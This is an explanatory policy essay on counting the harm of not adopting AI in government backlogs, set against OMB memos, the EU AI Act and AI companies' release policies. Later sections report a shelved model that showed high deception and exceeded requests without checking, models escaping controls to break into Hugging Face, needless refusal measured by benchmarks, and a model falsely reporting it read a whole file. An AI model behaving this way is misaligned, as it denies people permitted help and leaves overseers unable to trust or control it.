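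That worry applies especially to the exemption for internal deliberations, which an agency can stretch to cover almost any embarrassing discussion. Baron told the 2023 meeting that in research using Clinton administration records, machine-learning methods were about 70% accurate at sorting documents by whether their passages fell under this exemption. Newer models may do better, but agencies are also supposed to consider whether a release would do foreseeable harm, which often depends on facts that aren't in the document.

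The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published some test results for a redaction system it calls "Super Intelligence". In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, more than 11 a page, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. Staff checked some of those pages and found that it hadn't missed any names, personal addresses or identifying numbers. In another test, it processed 44,811 pages in about 19 hours. HHS puts the error rate for records submitted for its review at under 5%.

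Missing no names is good for privacy, but software could achieve that by blacking out every word. HHS gives no figure for unnecessary redactions, the error that worries Cuillier. The error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what HHS counts. A 5% rate in the first test would mean about 7,400 mistakes if it is the share of redactions that were wrong, or about 650 affected pages if it is the share of pages with a mistake.

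The whole job takes longer than eight hours, because analysts have to approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, one person would need about 26 working days to approve 148,813 of them. That may still be much quicker than marking the pages by hand, but someone who approves suggestions for five weeks may stop reading them closely.

HHS also wants the system to help it publish records before anyone asks. On 24 November 2026 it launched a searchable website with tens of thousands of government records, according to HHS (2026). Early publication could reduce the number of requests, as Kwoka has argued, but a name missed in redaction would then be visible to everyone rather than to one requester.

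In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated records requests for journalists for more than a decade, proposes sorting FOIA tasks by how much harm a mistake would do. Acknowledging a request, telling someone where it is in the queue and removing duplicate files are all low-risk. The State Department has a tool that also seems low-risk. It matches new requests with earlier ones and with records that are already public, so a bad match mostly wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Marshall also wants agencies to test whether a tool gets more records to people sooner.

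### Records that are open but hard to find

Many records aren't secret, but hardly anyone can find what is in them. The National Archives holds well over 10 billion pages, and most of the paper has never been scanned, according to the University of Maryland's *The National Archives Has Nearly 10B Undigitized Pages*. A box can easily hold 100 documents, and a researcher may open it and find that none is the one they need.

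Scanning produces a picture of the page, which software then has to turn into text. This is harder for handwriting than for print, and even a small error rate per character can garble many names. If the software gets 5% of characters wrong and the mistakes are independent, an eight-letter surname has a 66% chance of being transcribed correctly. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 92%.

Searching works with less accurate transcripts than quoting does, because a search needs to match only one correct copy of the name. If the surname appears three times, the chance that at least one copy is transcribed correctly is 96%, even at the higher error rate. An archive could therefore publish rough transcripts beside the scans long before the transcripts were accurate enough to quote. Someone would still have to look at the page to catch a misread digit in a date or a pension number.

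The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, updated in February 2026, lists each tool's purpose and stage of development but gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well the tools perform. A few are in full use, including one that helped find government records about Amelia Earhart's last flight and another that has tagged about two million digital records for museum visitors. The tools that could help researchers most are still pilots, including a catalogue search that looks for meaning rather than exact words, automatic descriptions of documents, and a search of Clinton-era White House email. A tool for FOIA requests is only planned.

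That is slow for an institution with hundreds of millions of unread emails, though some of the delay may be worth it. The Archives is testing two products for screening out personal information before it chooses one, which is what people who favour caution ask for.

Archives are wary of opening email collections because work messages sit in the same inbox as personal ones and medical bills. Lise Jaillant, a professor of digital cultural heritage, told Scientific American that archives often require researchers to visit in person to read digital files, if they allow access at all. A historian may therefore have to pay for a flight to read files that could be opened on any laptop.

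Software that reliably picked out the private messages would make it easier to open the rest. But Jaillant says there is little public email to train it on, partly for privacy reasons, and researchers still often use messages that investigators collected from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. So archives keep email closed because they can't screen it well, which makes it harder for researchers to build better screening tools. An archive could solve this problem by letting a few researchers use its computers to train and test their tools on the closed email and publish only the error rates.

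## Whether government rules count the harm of not acting

An archive that leaves its email closed because it has no screening tool rarely has to explain itself, while an agency that wants to use AI often has an assessment to write first. If that assessment covers only what the tool might do wrong, the harm of carrying on as before never gets written down. Four questions help to show whether a set of rules counts the harm of omission:

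1. Does anyone have to estimate how much harm the existing process does?
2. Does anyone have to compare the tool with the human baseline?
3. Can an official waive a safeguard because the safeguard would itself cause harm?
4. Does anyone have to justify a decision not to use a tool?

### The White House memos

The main US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy on how federal agencies operate. The Biden administration issued the first set in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) were struck by how much of the first memo survived,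 including the rule that an agency must follow a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler had contributed to the first memo.

Under M-24-10, an agency had to write an impact assessment before using AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment had to state the risks and the expected benefit, with the benefit measured if possible, for example in shorter waits. The agency also had to test the tool in realistic conditions and have someone outside the project review the results. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the risks", the agency was not supposed to use the tool.

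Shorter waits therefore counted in a tool's favour, but nobody had to estimate the harm existing waits were causing. If an agency could not measure the benefit, it had to show that AI suited the task better than "alternative strategies", which is a loose comparison with the human baseline.

The word "meaningfully" could matter a lot in a large agency. If the hypothetical tool that saves 20 days on every claim also added 1.7 wrongful denials per hundred claims, each delaying a claimant by 1,100 days, it would still save 130 days per hundred claims. An official might well decide that this doesn't meaningfully outweigh the risks, yet over VA's 3 million claims a year it would save 3.9 million days. But if the true figure were 1.9 denials per hundred, the tool would add 2.7 million days of waiting a year. Agencies seldom know error rates that precisely, so it is reasonable to want a margin. But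 the margin always favours the existing process, whose error rate may be just as uncertain.

M-25-21 dropped that test. An official now signs to accept the risk, and the impact assessment must cover the alternative to using AI in more detail. For AI that OMB calls high-impact, agencies must assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and document the potential impacts "of using or not using AI". Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

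The phrase about not using AI is a small step towards counting the harm of omission. It comes in a sentence about privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so an agency could read it as covering only those. OMB doesn't ask agencies to quantify the harm. Elsewhere in the memo, it defines the risks agencies must manage as ones "resulting from the use of AI", which excludes any harm from not having a tool. Agencies have to write the assessment only before they deploy high-impact AI, so an agency that never proposes a tool doesn't have to consider what happens without it.

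### Waiving a safeguard that does harm

Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular tool. The officer must decide in writing that meeting the requirement "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that M-25-21 kept this process from the earlier memo. A VA official could argue, for example, that six months of review for a tool that finds medical records would leave veterans without money for longer. OMB counts access to critical government services among the things that high-impact AI can affect, which leaves room for this argument.

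M-24-10 also let agencies waive the right to opt out of AI. People could normally have a human handle their case instead, but the officer could remove that option by showing that the human alternative would be less fair. OMB thus openly accepted that the human process is sometimes more harmful. M-25-21 has no general right to opt out, so it doesn't need the waiver. Even M-24-10 didn't require an opt-out from tools used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, although Robodebt and MiDAS showed how much harm accusations by software can do.

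Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 feared that chief AI officers would have too much discretion to grant waivers. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that it had added an annual certification of every waiver and a public summary of the reasons. M-25-21 kept both requirements, and officers must also report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

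These are sensible checks on abuse, but they favor dropping the tool. An officer who thinks a safeguard is doing harm has to write a determination, renew it every year and publish a summary, yet can drop the tool without writing anything.

M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the practices where they can. M-24-10 exempted testing in controlled conditions but generally not in real-world use. The newer exemption resembles the gradual release that Grabowski suggested for drugs, but he wanted results tracked closely in return for early access. An agency that uses the exemption without keeping good records would take on the risk of a trial but learn little from it.

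### Tools the memos miss

OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Any model that learns from data counts as AI, even a simple one such as Friedler and Selbst's example of a VA health-risk score that uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But software that refuses pensions by applying fixed rules doesn't count. Some commenters asked OMB to cover automated decision systems in general, and OMB declined because such systems don't always rely on AI.

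Robodebt and MiDAS would probably have fallen outside this definition. OMB applies its rules only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, so most of VA's software for survivors' claims would probably fall outside it too, except possibly the part that reads scanned documents. Whether a tool counts as AI also matters for VA's screening of medical questionnaires, because OMB presumes that AI for detecting fraud against government services is high-impact, but VA says its tool is not AI.

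OMB's list of AI uses presumed to be high-impact includes AI whose output is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, but it does not include FOIA processing. Adam Marshall, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this omission "a mistake that should be rectified". Marshall adds that a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee asked the Justice Department in 2024 to issue guidance on AI in FOIA work, and that the department had not done so by September 2026.

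AI used for FOIA can still be covered even though FOIA isn't on the list. OMB's general definition includes AI with a significant effect on privacy or on information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified, and a redaction tool that missed Social Security numbers would seem to fit. But unless somebody at the agency notices that a tool fits, the agency has no duty to compare it with the existing process or to record what would happen without it. Putting FOIA on the list could therefore help people who worry about delay as well as people who worry about secrecy.

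The drawback is extra paperwork for harmless tools, so Marshall would vary the scrutiny by task. Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that develops AI tools with agencies, raised the same problem with OMB's draft of M-24-10. It warned that software for reading scanned text or searching files could face the same procedures as software that decides cases. As an extreme example, it noted that the Postal Service can't let each person who mails a letter opt out of software that reads handwritten digits. RegLab also wanted agencies to be allowed to use a tool with some bias if the existing process was more biased.

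Both final memos apply the strictest rules only when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. This exempts many search tools, as RegLab wanted. It may also exempt a search tool that misses a crucial medical record, because a human rater formally makes the decision. In its reply to the comments, OMB said that testing a summarising tool would differ greatly depending on whether staff used it for news articles or for veterans' benefit applications.

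Neither memo covers AI in national security systems. If the State Department's cable classifier runs on one, neither OMB's safeguards nor its instructions to adopt AI faster apply to it.

### The PACT Act's rule against end-to-end automation

The PACT Act required VA to address several principles in a plan for modernising its benefits technology from 2023 to 2027. One was that automation "should not be end-to-end", with claims processors still approving claims. Congress also wanted automation to make decisions faster and more accurate without weakening applicants' right to a fair process or VA's duty to notify them.

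Congress therefore treated delay as a problem to solve. But the principles include no waiver like OMB's for safeguards that do more harm than good. They are also oddly strict about approvals, where a software mistake does the claimant the least immediate harm.

VA sent Congress its plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. The VA Office of Inspector General found that neither document disclosed that VA's software was handling some survivors' claims from start to finish and granting them. The inspector general recommended that VA ask its lawyers whether the plan complied with the act. VA agreed in principle, consulted them, and told the inspector general it was considering what to do next.

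Following the principle need not have slowed these claims much. The software granted about 8,100 in the year the auditors studied. If a claims processor had spent 15 minutes checking each one, the checks would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. Families would also have waited for someone to open the file, but with enough staff that might have added only a day or two. The auditors found some wrong payments among the automatic grants, so the checks could easily have been worth the time if the processor read the evidence properly.

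VA also had a fair case for an exception, because this system could grant claims but not refuse them. VA gained speed but left the practice out of its plan, so Congress had no chance to decide whether the speed was worth the risk.

### Two voluntary frameworks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary, though OMB encouraged agencies to draw on it in M-24-10. Organisations that use it work through the following steps:

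1. Describe the system's purpose and setting, and document its potential benefits and costs. The costs include non-monetary ones, such as the harm from errors.
2. Measure the risks and how well the system performs.
3. Decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it, taking into account any workable alternatives that don't use AI.
4. Manage the remaining risks and keep monitoring the system.

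NIST's concept of risk includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. NIST also recognises that software meant to assist or replace human judgment needs a baseline for comparison, but says this is hard to standardise because people and software do the same task in different ways. This comparison matters most for a backlog, yet NIST gives no method for making it, and an organisation can follow most of the framework without estimating how much harm its present delays cause.

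GAO published its own accountability framework in 2021, and Thomas recommended it to VA in July 2026. Its practices cover governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under the framework, agencies should set clear goals for a system, choose ways to measure its performance and keep checking that it is still useful. VA could make shorter waits a goal and use its raters' error rate as the benchmark, but the framework leaves that choice to the agency.

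GAO counted the people who died or went bankrupt during Social Security appeals, which shows that an agency can at least begin to estimate the harm of its existing process. VA could do the same for people with claims in its backlog.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Marshall calls this a good basic formulation and would use it for the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The definition could in principle cover harm from a slow manual process, since a late pension can harm a veteran, as can a wrong decision. But the AI Act places duties only on people who supply or use AI systems, so a benefits office that uses none has nothing to assess under it.

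The act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Dutch childcare classifier would probably qualify. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Before first using one, a public body has to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, how, and what the body would do about it. The body doesn't have to estimate how many people the existing process harms, or show that the system makes fewer mistakes than staff.

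Before adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, the European Commission has to consider how much good AI could do there as well as the harm. The law places less emphasis on benefits when a welfare office is choosing a tool, and mostly requires the office to consider possible harms.

A system on the high-risk list can lose that status, and so avoid the strictest rules, if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile individuals. Software that sorts incoming post might qualify, but software that assesses a claimant's health probably wouldn't. National authorities can also allow a high-risk system into use before its compliance checks are finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. This exception takes into account that people can die while waiting for a safeguard. A backlog of pension claims would rarely meet that standard,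 though, and the supplier would still have to complete the checks.

Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk rules. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for benefits systems and other listed uses had been due in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those for AI built into products follow on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidance they need before they have to comply.

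The postponement shows that EU lawmakers consider the harm of imposing a safeguard too early. But delaying a safeguard can also harm people through inaction. If a benefits office uses a faulty system in 2027, people wrongly refused benefits will lack protections that the original timetable would have given them.

### How the frameworks compare

| | Estimate the harm of the existing process? | Compare with the human baseline? | Waive a safeguard that does harm? | Justify not using a tool? |
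|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (replaced in 2025) | No | Partly, through "alternative strategies" | Yes | No |
| M-25-21 | Partly, through the impacts of "not using AI" | Yes, for high-impact AI | Yes | No |
| NIST framework | No | Encouraged, but with no set method | Nothing binding to waive | No |
| GAO framework | Not specifically | Not specifically | Nothing binding to waive | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Only for exceptional reasons | No |
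| PACT Act principles | No | Partly, since automation should improve speed and accuracy | No | No |

M-25-21 comes closest to counting the harm of not acting. It requires large agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI, but it doesn't require an agency to justify not using a tool. An agency can meet the requirement without mentioning a tool that would have helped its claimants.

Canada asks more directly about the effects of not acting. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire about automated decision systems. It has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The government's *Text changes to the AIA tool* includes the question "What would be the consequence of not deploying the system?" One possible answer is that the department couldn't deliver the service at all. The department must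 also say whether it considered options without automation and, if so, why it preferred to automate.

Departments can raise a backlog in their answers. In one completed questionnaire, published as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, officials expected a machine-learning model to reduce a backlog of employment insurance recalculations by picking out the cases that mattered most. But a department fills in the form because it wants to automate something, so it has an incentive to describe the consequences of not automating as serious. The departments that most need to consider those consequences may never fill in the form, because they have no plans to automate.

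Under FOIA, an agency with a predictable backlog must show progress in reducing it before a court gives the agency more time. This is the nearest thing to a duty to justify inaction. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a judge could reasonably ask why the agency had ignored a proven search tool.

### The defence of one-sided rules

Rules that cover only the harm AI might do have a reasonable defence. Agencies already face pressure to work faster from claimants, Congress and their own budgets, so a safety rule only needs to counterbalance that pressure, without repeating the case for speed.

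Federal agencies do face pressure to adopt AI. In memo M-25-21, OMB tells them to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks. The campaign group Public Citizen complains that the memo pushes agencies to adopt AI swiftly, and Marshall describes the White House's general line as "all-gas, no-brakes". VA does not seem reluctant to use AI. According to Thomas, it reported 40 uses in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025, though some of that growth may come from more complete reporting.

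The defence depends on how strongly officials feel each kind of harm. Suppose an official adopts a tool when

a × days of waiting saved > b × days of waiting added by errors

where a and b measure how much weight the official gives to each. The official chooses well when a and b are equal. Pressure for speed makes a larger than b, and a one-sided rule corrects this by raising b.

Suppose a VA manager gives full weight to days saved but only half weight to days added by errors. A tool that saves 2,000 days per hundred claims but adds 2,750 through wrongful denials does more harm than good, but the manager counts the 2,750 days as 1,375 and adopts it. Under a safety rule that doubles the weight on errors, the manager would count all 2,750 days and reject the tool.

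Suppose an archivist gives errors full weight but delay only half, because a leaked secret makes the news, unlike a closed file. A tool that saves 2,000 days of delay and adds 1,100 days' worth of errors is worth having, but the archivist counts the savings as only 1,000 and rejects it. The same safety rule doubles the count for errors to 2,200, which moves the archivist further from the right answer.

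### Agencies that feel little pressure

The archivist's position is fairly common in records work, where people who are refused a harmless document rarely know enough to complain. That may be one reason the National Archives was still only piloting most of its search tools for researchers in early 2026. The Archives is also short of money and staff, but nobody seems to be pressing it to go faster the way Congress presses VA.

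RegLab described a similar problem in benefits agencies in 2023, writing that innovation there often happens despite "high levels of risk-aversion and inertia". Its members want agencies to adopt more technology, so they are not neutral, but several had worked inside government. They wrote this before M-25-21, and the pressure to adopt AI may have grown since. That weakens the defence, because a rule designed to balance one president's enthusiasm for AI could still be in force under a president who doesn't share it.

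Pressure can vary within a single agency. VA gets credit when its claims backlog falls, but a tool that helped veterans waiting on appeals would do less to improve the figures that VA's leaders quote. Pressure to adopt AI also differs from pressure to shorten waits, because an agency can add dozens of tools to its inventory without any claimant getting an answer sooner.

A better argument for keeping the rules one-sided is that officials could abuse a requirement to count the harm of waiting. An agency keen on a bad tool could exaggerate the backlog's effects to get the tool approved. The Australian government's expected savings similarly gave it a reason to ignore warnings about Robodebt. M-25-21 partly guards against this by having someone who didn't work on the tool review the impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and may want the same savings.

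Agencies could instead explain their refusals without loosening any safeguard. Each year, an agency with a large backlog could publish a short list of the tools it had tested, paused or rejected, with a reason for each. VA, for example, could tell veterans in one sentence whether it paused its Smart Ratings Recommendation indefinitely because the tool failed a test or because funding ran out.

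## Whether AI companies' safety policies count the harm of not acting

VA can explain why it paused a tool, but it has no say over a model that the supplier never releases. AI companies decide when to release a model and what it should refuse to do. Either decision can leave an agency without help, and separate documents govern the two.

### What makes a company hold a model back

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. These frameworks mainly deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

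Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google generally tests a new model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches one of the listed danger levels, Google holds it until an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. That body can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model and whether similar models are already public. The listed factors don't include what people lose if the release is delayed.

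Google considers the downsides of caution when it decides how heavily to guard a model against theft. For models that could help with cyberattacks, it considers the strictest security probably not worth the "costs to innovation". For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stricter security despite the effect on innovation. The harm of a slow pension decision would count only indirectly, as a distant part of "innovation". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

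OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and the higher "Critical" level requires stronger ones. OpenAI acknowledges the benefits of AI in the framework's introduction, but it decides whether to release a model based on whether the safeguards are good enough. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

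Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to counting the harm of not acting. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must analyze the benefits separately only if the whole industry's risk is high and it is defending its own models partly by comparison with other companies' models. For that analysis, the policy lists as considerations Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Anthropic could also include shorter queues for welfare benefits, but the policy doesn't require it to.

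Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has committed to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then waits until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
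2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It then waits until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had reached the research threshold, so these commitments now depend mostly on what its competitors do. It can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing a harm of not acting. It argued that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument could be right, though it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models. It covers the harm of a more dangerous AI industry but leaves out harms such as a longer wait for a pension.

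None of the three companies' frameworks requires the company to justify holding a model back, so on this point they are no better than the government rules.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI withheld the model because of this behaviour, not because of a newly discovered ability to help attackers.

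Customers lost something when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But the loss was fairly brief, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, one or two months after the planned date. Customers with access to GPT-6 Astra could keep using it until then.

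For a benefits office, the hold probably prevented more harm than it caused. Decision support works only if people can trust what the software reports about its own search. If a model skips half a medical file but reports that it read the whole file, the rater has no reason to check. An office that adopted such a model would process claims faster but refuse more veterans who qualified, and it might need an audit to discover the wrongful refusals.

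OpenAI had already slowed down that summer. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models had escaped their controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten security, according to its *Path to Astra*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it confirmed the shelving, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any such run.

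Governments can also cause delay. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer. A staged release lets some people benefit while others wait, much like the gradual release Grabowski proposed for drugs. How much it helps people in a backlog depends on how early public agencies get access.

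### Why catastrophe thresholds leave out pensions

A threshold is meant to stop a company from weighing a severe risk against a model's benefits. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, its developer has to fix that before release, however many people the model would help with paperwork. Otherwise, a company could always find enough small benefits to justify the release. The defence of one-sided government rules applies here too, since the company already has a strong financial reason to release early.

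Sales are a weak measure of the harm of not acting because they reflect what customers will pay, not what the people those customers serve lose by waiting. VA might pay for a model, but the veterans in its queue don't, and neither do historians waiting for files. A company could therefore face strong pressure to release a model for programmers and very little to release one that reads old medical records.

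A rough calculation shows how much the missing benefits could matter. If a new model would take 20 days off every VA claim and its developer holds it for 60 days, the hold affects about 490,000 claims and adds nearly 10 million days of waiting in total, or about 27,000 years. If the hold lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 1 in 10,000, it saves 100 lives on average, with about 270 years of added waiting per life saved. Many people would accept that, since most successful claimants get back pay. If the hold lowers the chance by only 1 in 10 million, the added waiting is about 270,000 years per life saved, which is much harder to defend.

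Nobody knows which probability is more accurate, so counting the benefits wouldn't settle the decision. The example also assumes that no model already on sale could save the same 20 days. If an older model could save 15 days, the hold would do a quarter as much harm.

OpenAI does count the harm of withholding AI in one area. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. It calls for governments and AI companies to get advanced models to those defenders before the window closes. OpenAI sells such models, but the argument is reasonable. It also fits easily into a framework for preventing catastrophes, because delaying a tool for defenders can lead to a disastrous attack, whereas delaying a tool for handling pensions rarely leads to harm that such a framework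 tracks.

### Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

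The wait applies to building the next model, so a company could still sell the one it has just finished. Staff could also keep working on the next model with older tools, so each wait should delay it by less than the full 60 to 90 days. But the delays would add up, and after three waits frontier models could be as much as six to nine months behind where they would otherwise have been.

Delaying a model's release by 90 days can do harm even when public agencies adopt technology slowly. An agency that always adopts a model exactly two years after its release would still get each one 90 days late. The delay is harmless only if something else is holding the agency up, as VA officials say procurement and privacy rules do. Until those obstacles are removed, a slightly better model will mostly go unused, like the current one.

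### What the models refuse

Withholding can also happen in individual answers. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should think and behave, treats the risks of too much caution as being just as real as the risks of doing harm. It says an unhelpful answer usually has a downside, even when it is the right choice. Claude is supposed to imagine the whole range of people who might send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. This guidance comes much closer to weighing the harm of not acting than anything in Anthropic's release policy.

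The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping with biological weapons, which work more like Foot's rule against doing harm. They limit what Claude may do but don't require it to prevent other people's attacks. Claude can therefore always obey them by refusing, although Anthropic warns that a refusal may still be wrong for other reasons.

OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the public rules for its models' behaviour. It tells its models to assume that people mean well and, when a full answer would be unsafe, to help as far as they safely can.

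Researchers measure needless refusal by asking models harmless questions that look dangerous. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 of them, including one about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, a Meta model, refused more than a third outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested many more models and found that the ones better at refusing harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Both tests predate today's models and used short questions rather than case files, so their percentages are a poor guide to what an agency would see now.

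Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can matter when a file takes many requests to process. If a model wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, and working through a veteran's records takes 300 requests, about 26% of files will have at least one refusal. Refusals are more likely in some files, such as those containing a claim about exposure to nerve agents or an old cable about a nuclear test, because they contain the kind of words that safeguards screen for.

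How the software handles a refusal matters more than the refusal rate. If it passes the refused page to a person, the office loses a few minutes, but if it leaves the page out of the summary without notice, a veteran could lose a pension because of a safeguard against chemical weapons. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining and not pass off a watered-down answer as its best work, but the agency also has to build its system so that somebody sees the refusal.

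### Restricted access

A company can reduce the harm a safeguard causes by removing it for people it trusts. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic (2026) published the idea behind this as a plan in October 2024. Under the plan, the company would vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their use, and adjust the safeguards for those that passed. The second criterion makes benefits a direct part of the decision. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI and Google also limit their most cyber-capable systems to approved users. It comments that what businesses can buy off the shelf therefore lags behind what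 the companies know their models can do.

OpenAI has also started a release with restricted access, giving GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before anyone else, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Most claims work would need only the general version, since reading a pension file doesn't require finding security flaws. Agencies whose ordinary records cover dangerous subjects are a harder case. An archive reviewing Cold War papers on biological weapons might need a model with fewer safeguards than Fable, yet it is neither a cybersecurity firm nor a biomedical laboratory. Opening the programme to such archives would be a simple fix, provided they could keep both the model and the papers secure. Vetting also takes time, and a slow approval process would add another delay.

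### When a supplier and an agency fall out

An agency can also lose a model it already uses. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered every federal agency, including civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute, to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March.

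By then some civilian agencies had started to switch. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the State Department had moved its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was nearly a year old. The chatbot kept running through the dispute, though staff may have noticed a worse model.

Staff use a general chatbot for many small jobs and can judge its answers as they go, so it is easy to replace. A tool that reads medical evidence is harder to replace because a new model will make different mistakes, and the agency's old error rates will no longer apply. The agency would have to choose between using an untested replacement and going back to reading by hand while it runs the tests again. It could avoid that choice by keeping a second model tested and ready, but it would have to test everything twice.

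Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons may well be worth defending, and the government may have had fair reasons for not wanting a supplier to set terms. But neither side's position depended on what would happen to people waiting on civilian agencies. A narrower order, covering only the disputed military contracts, would have avoided the risk to those people without requiring either side to concede.

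### Slower frontier models and tools that already exist

Useful tools don't always need frontier models. The State Department's cable review ran on a modest classifier in 2023, and VA's rules engine doesn't need a language model at all. If every AI company stopped training new models, both tools would keep working, and other agencies could copy them.

Someone can support slowing frontier AI without opposing the use of AI in a claims office, though people sometimes confuse the two. The same person could consistently want a company to wait 90 days before using its newest model to help build the next, and want VA to buy a better search tool this month. A ban on using existing models would be very different from such a delay, because it would take away tools that agencies have already tested. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this distinction, since its benefits analysis covers maintaining existing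 models as well as developing new ones.

The distinction is less reassuring for messy files, such as emails with several kinds of attachment or long medical records that are partly handwritten. The language model in the Home Office's asylum pilot produced some unusable summaries even from single interviews. Stronger models should cope better, so a delay to the most advanced models could make some of the hardest cases wait longer for a usable tool.

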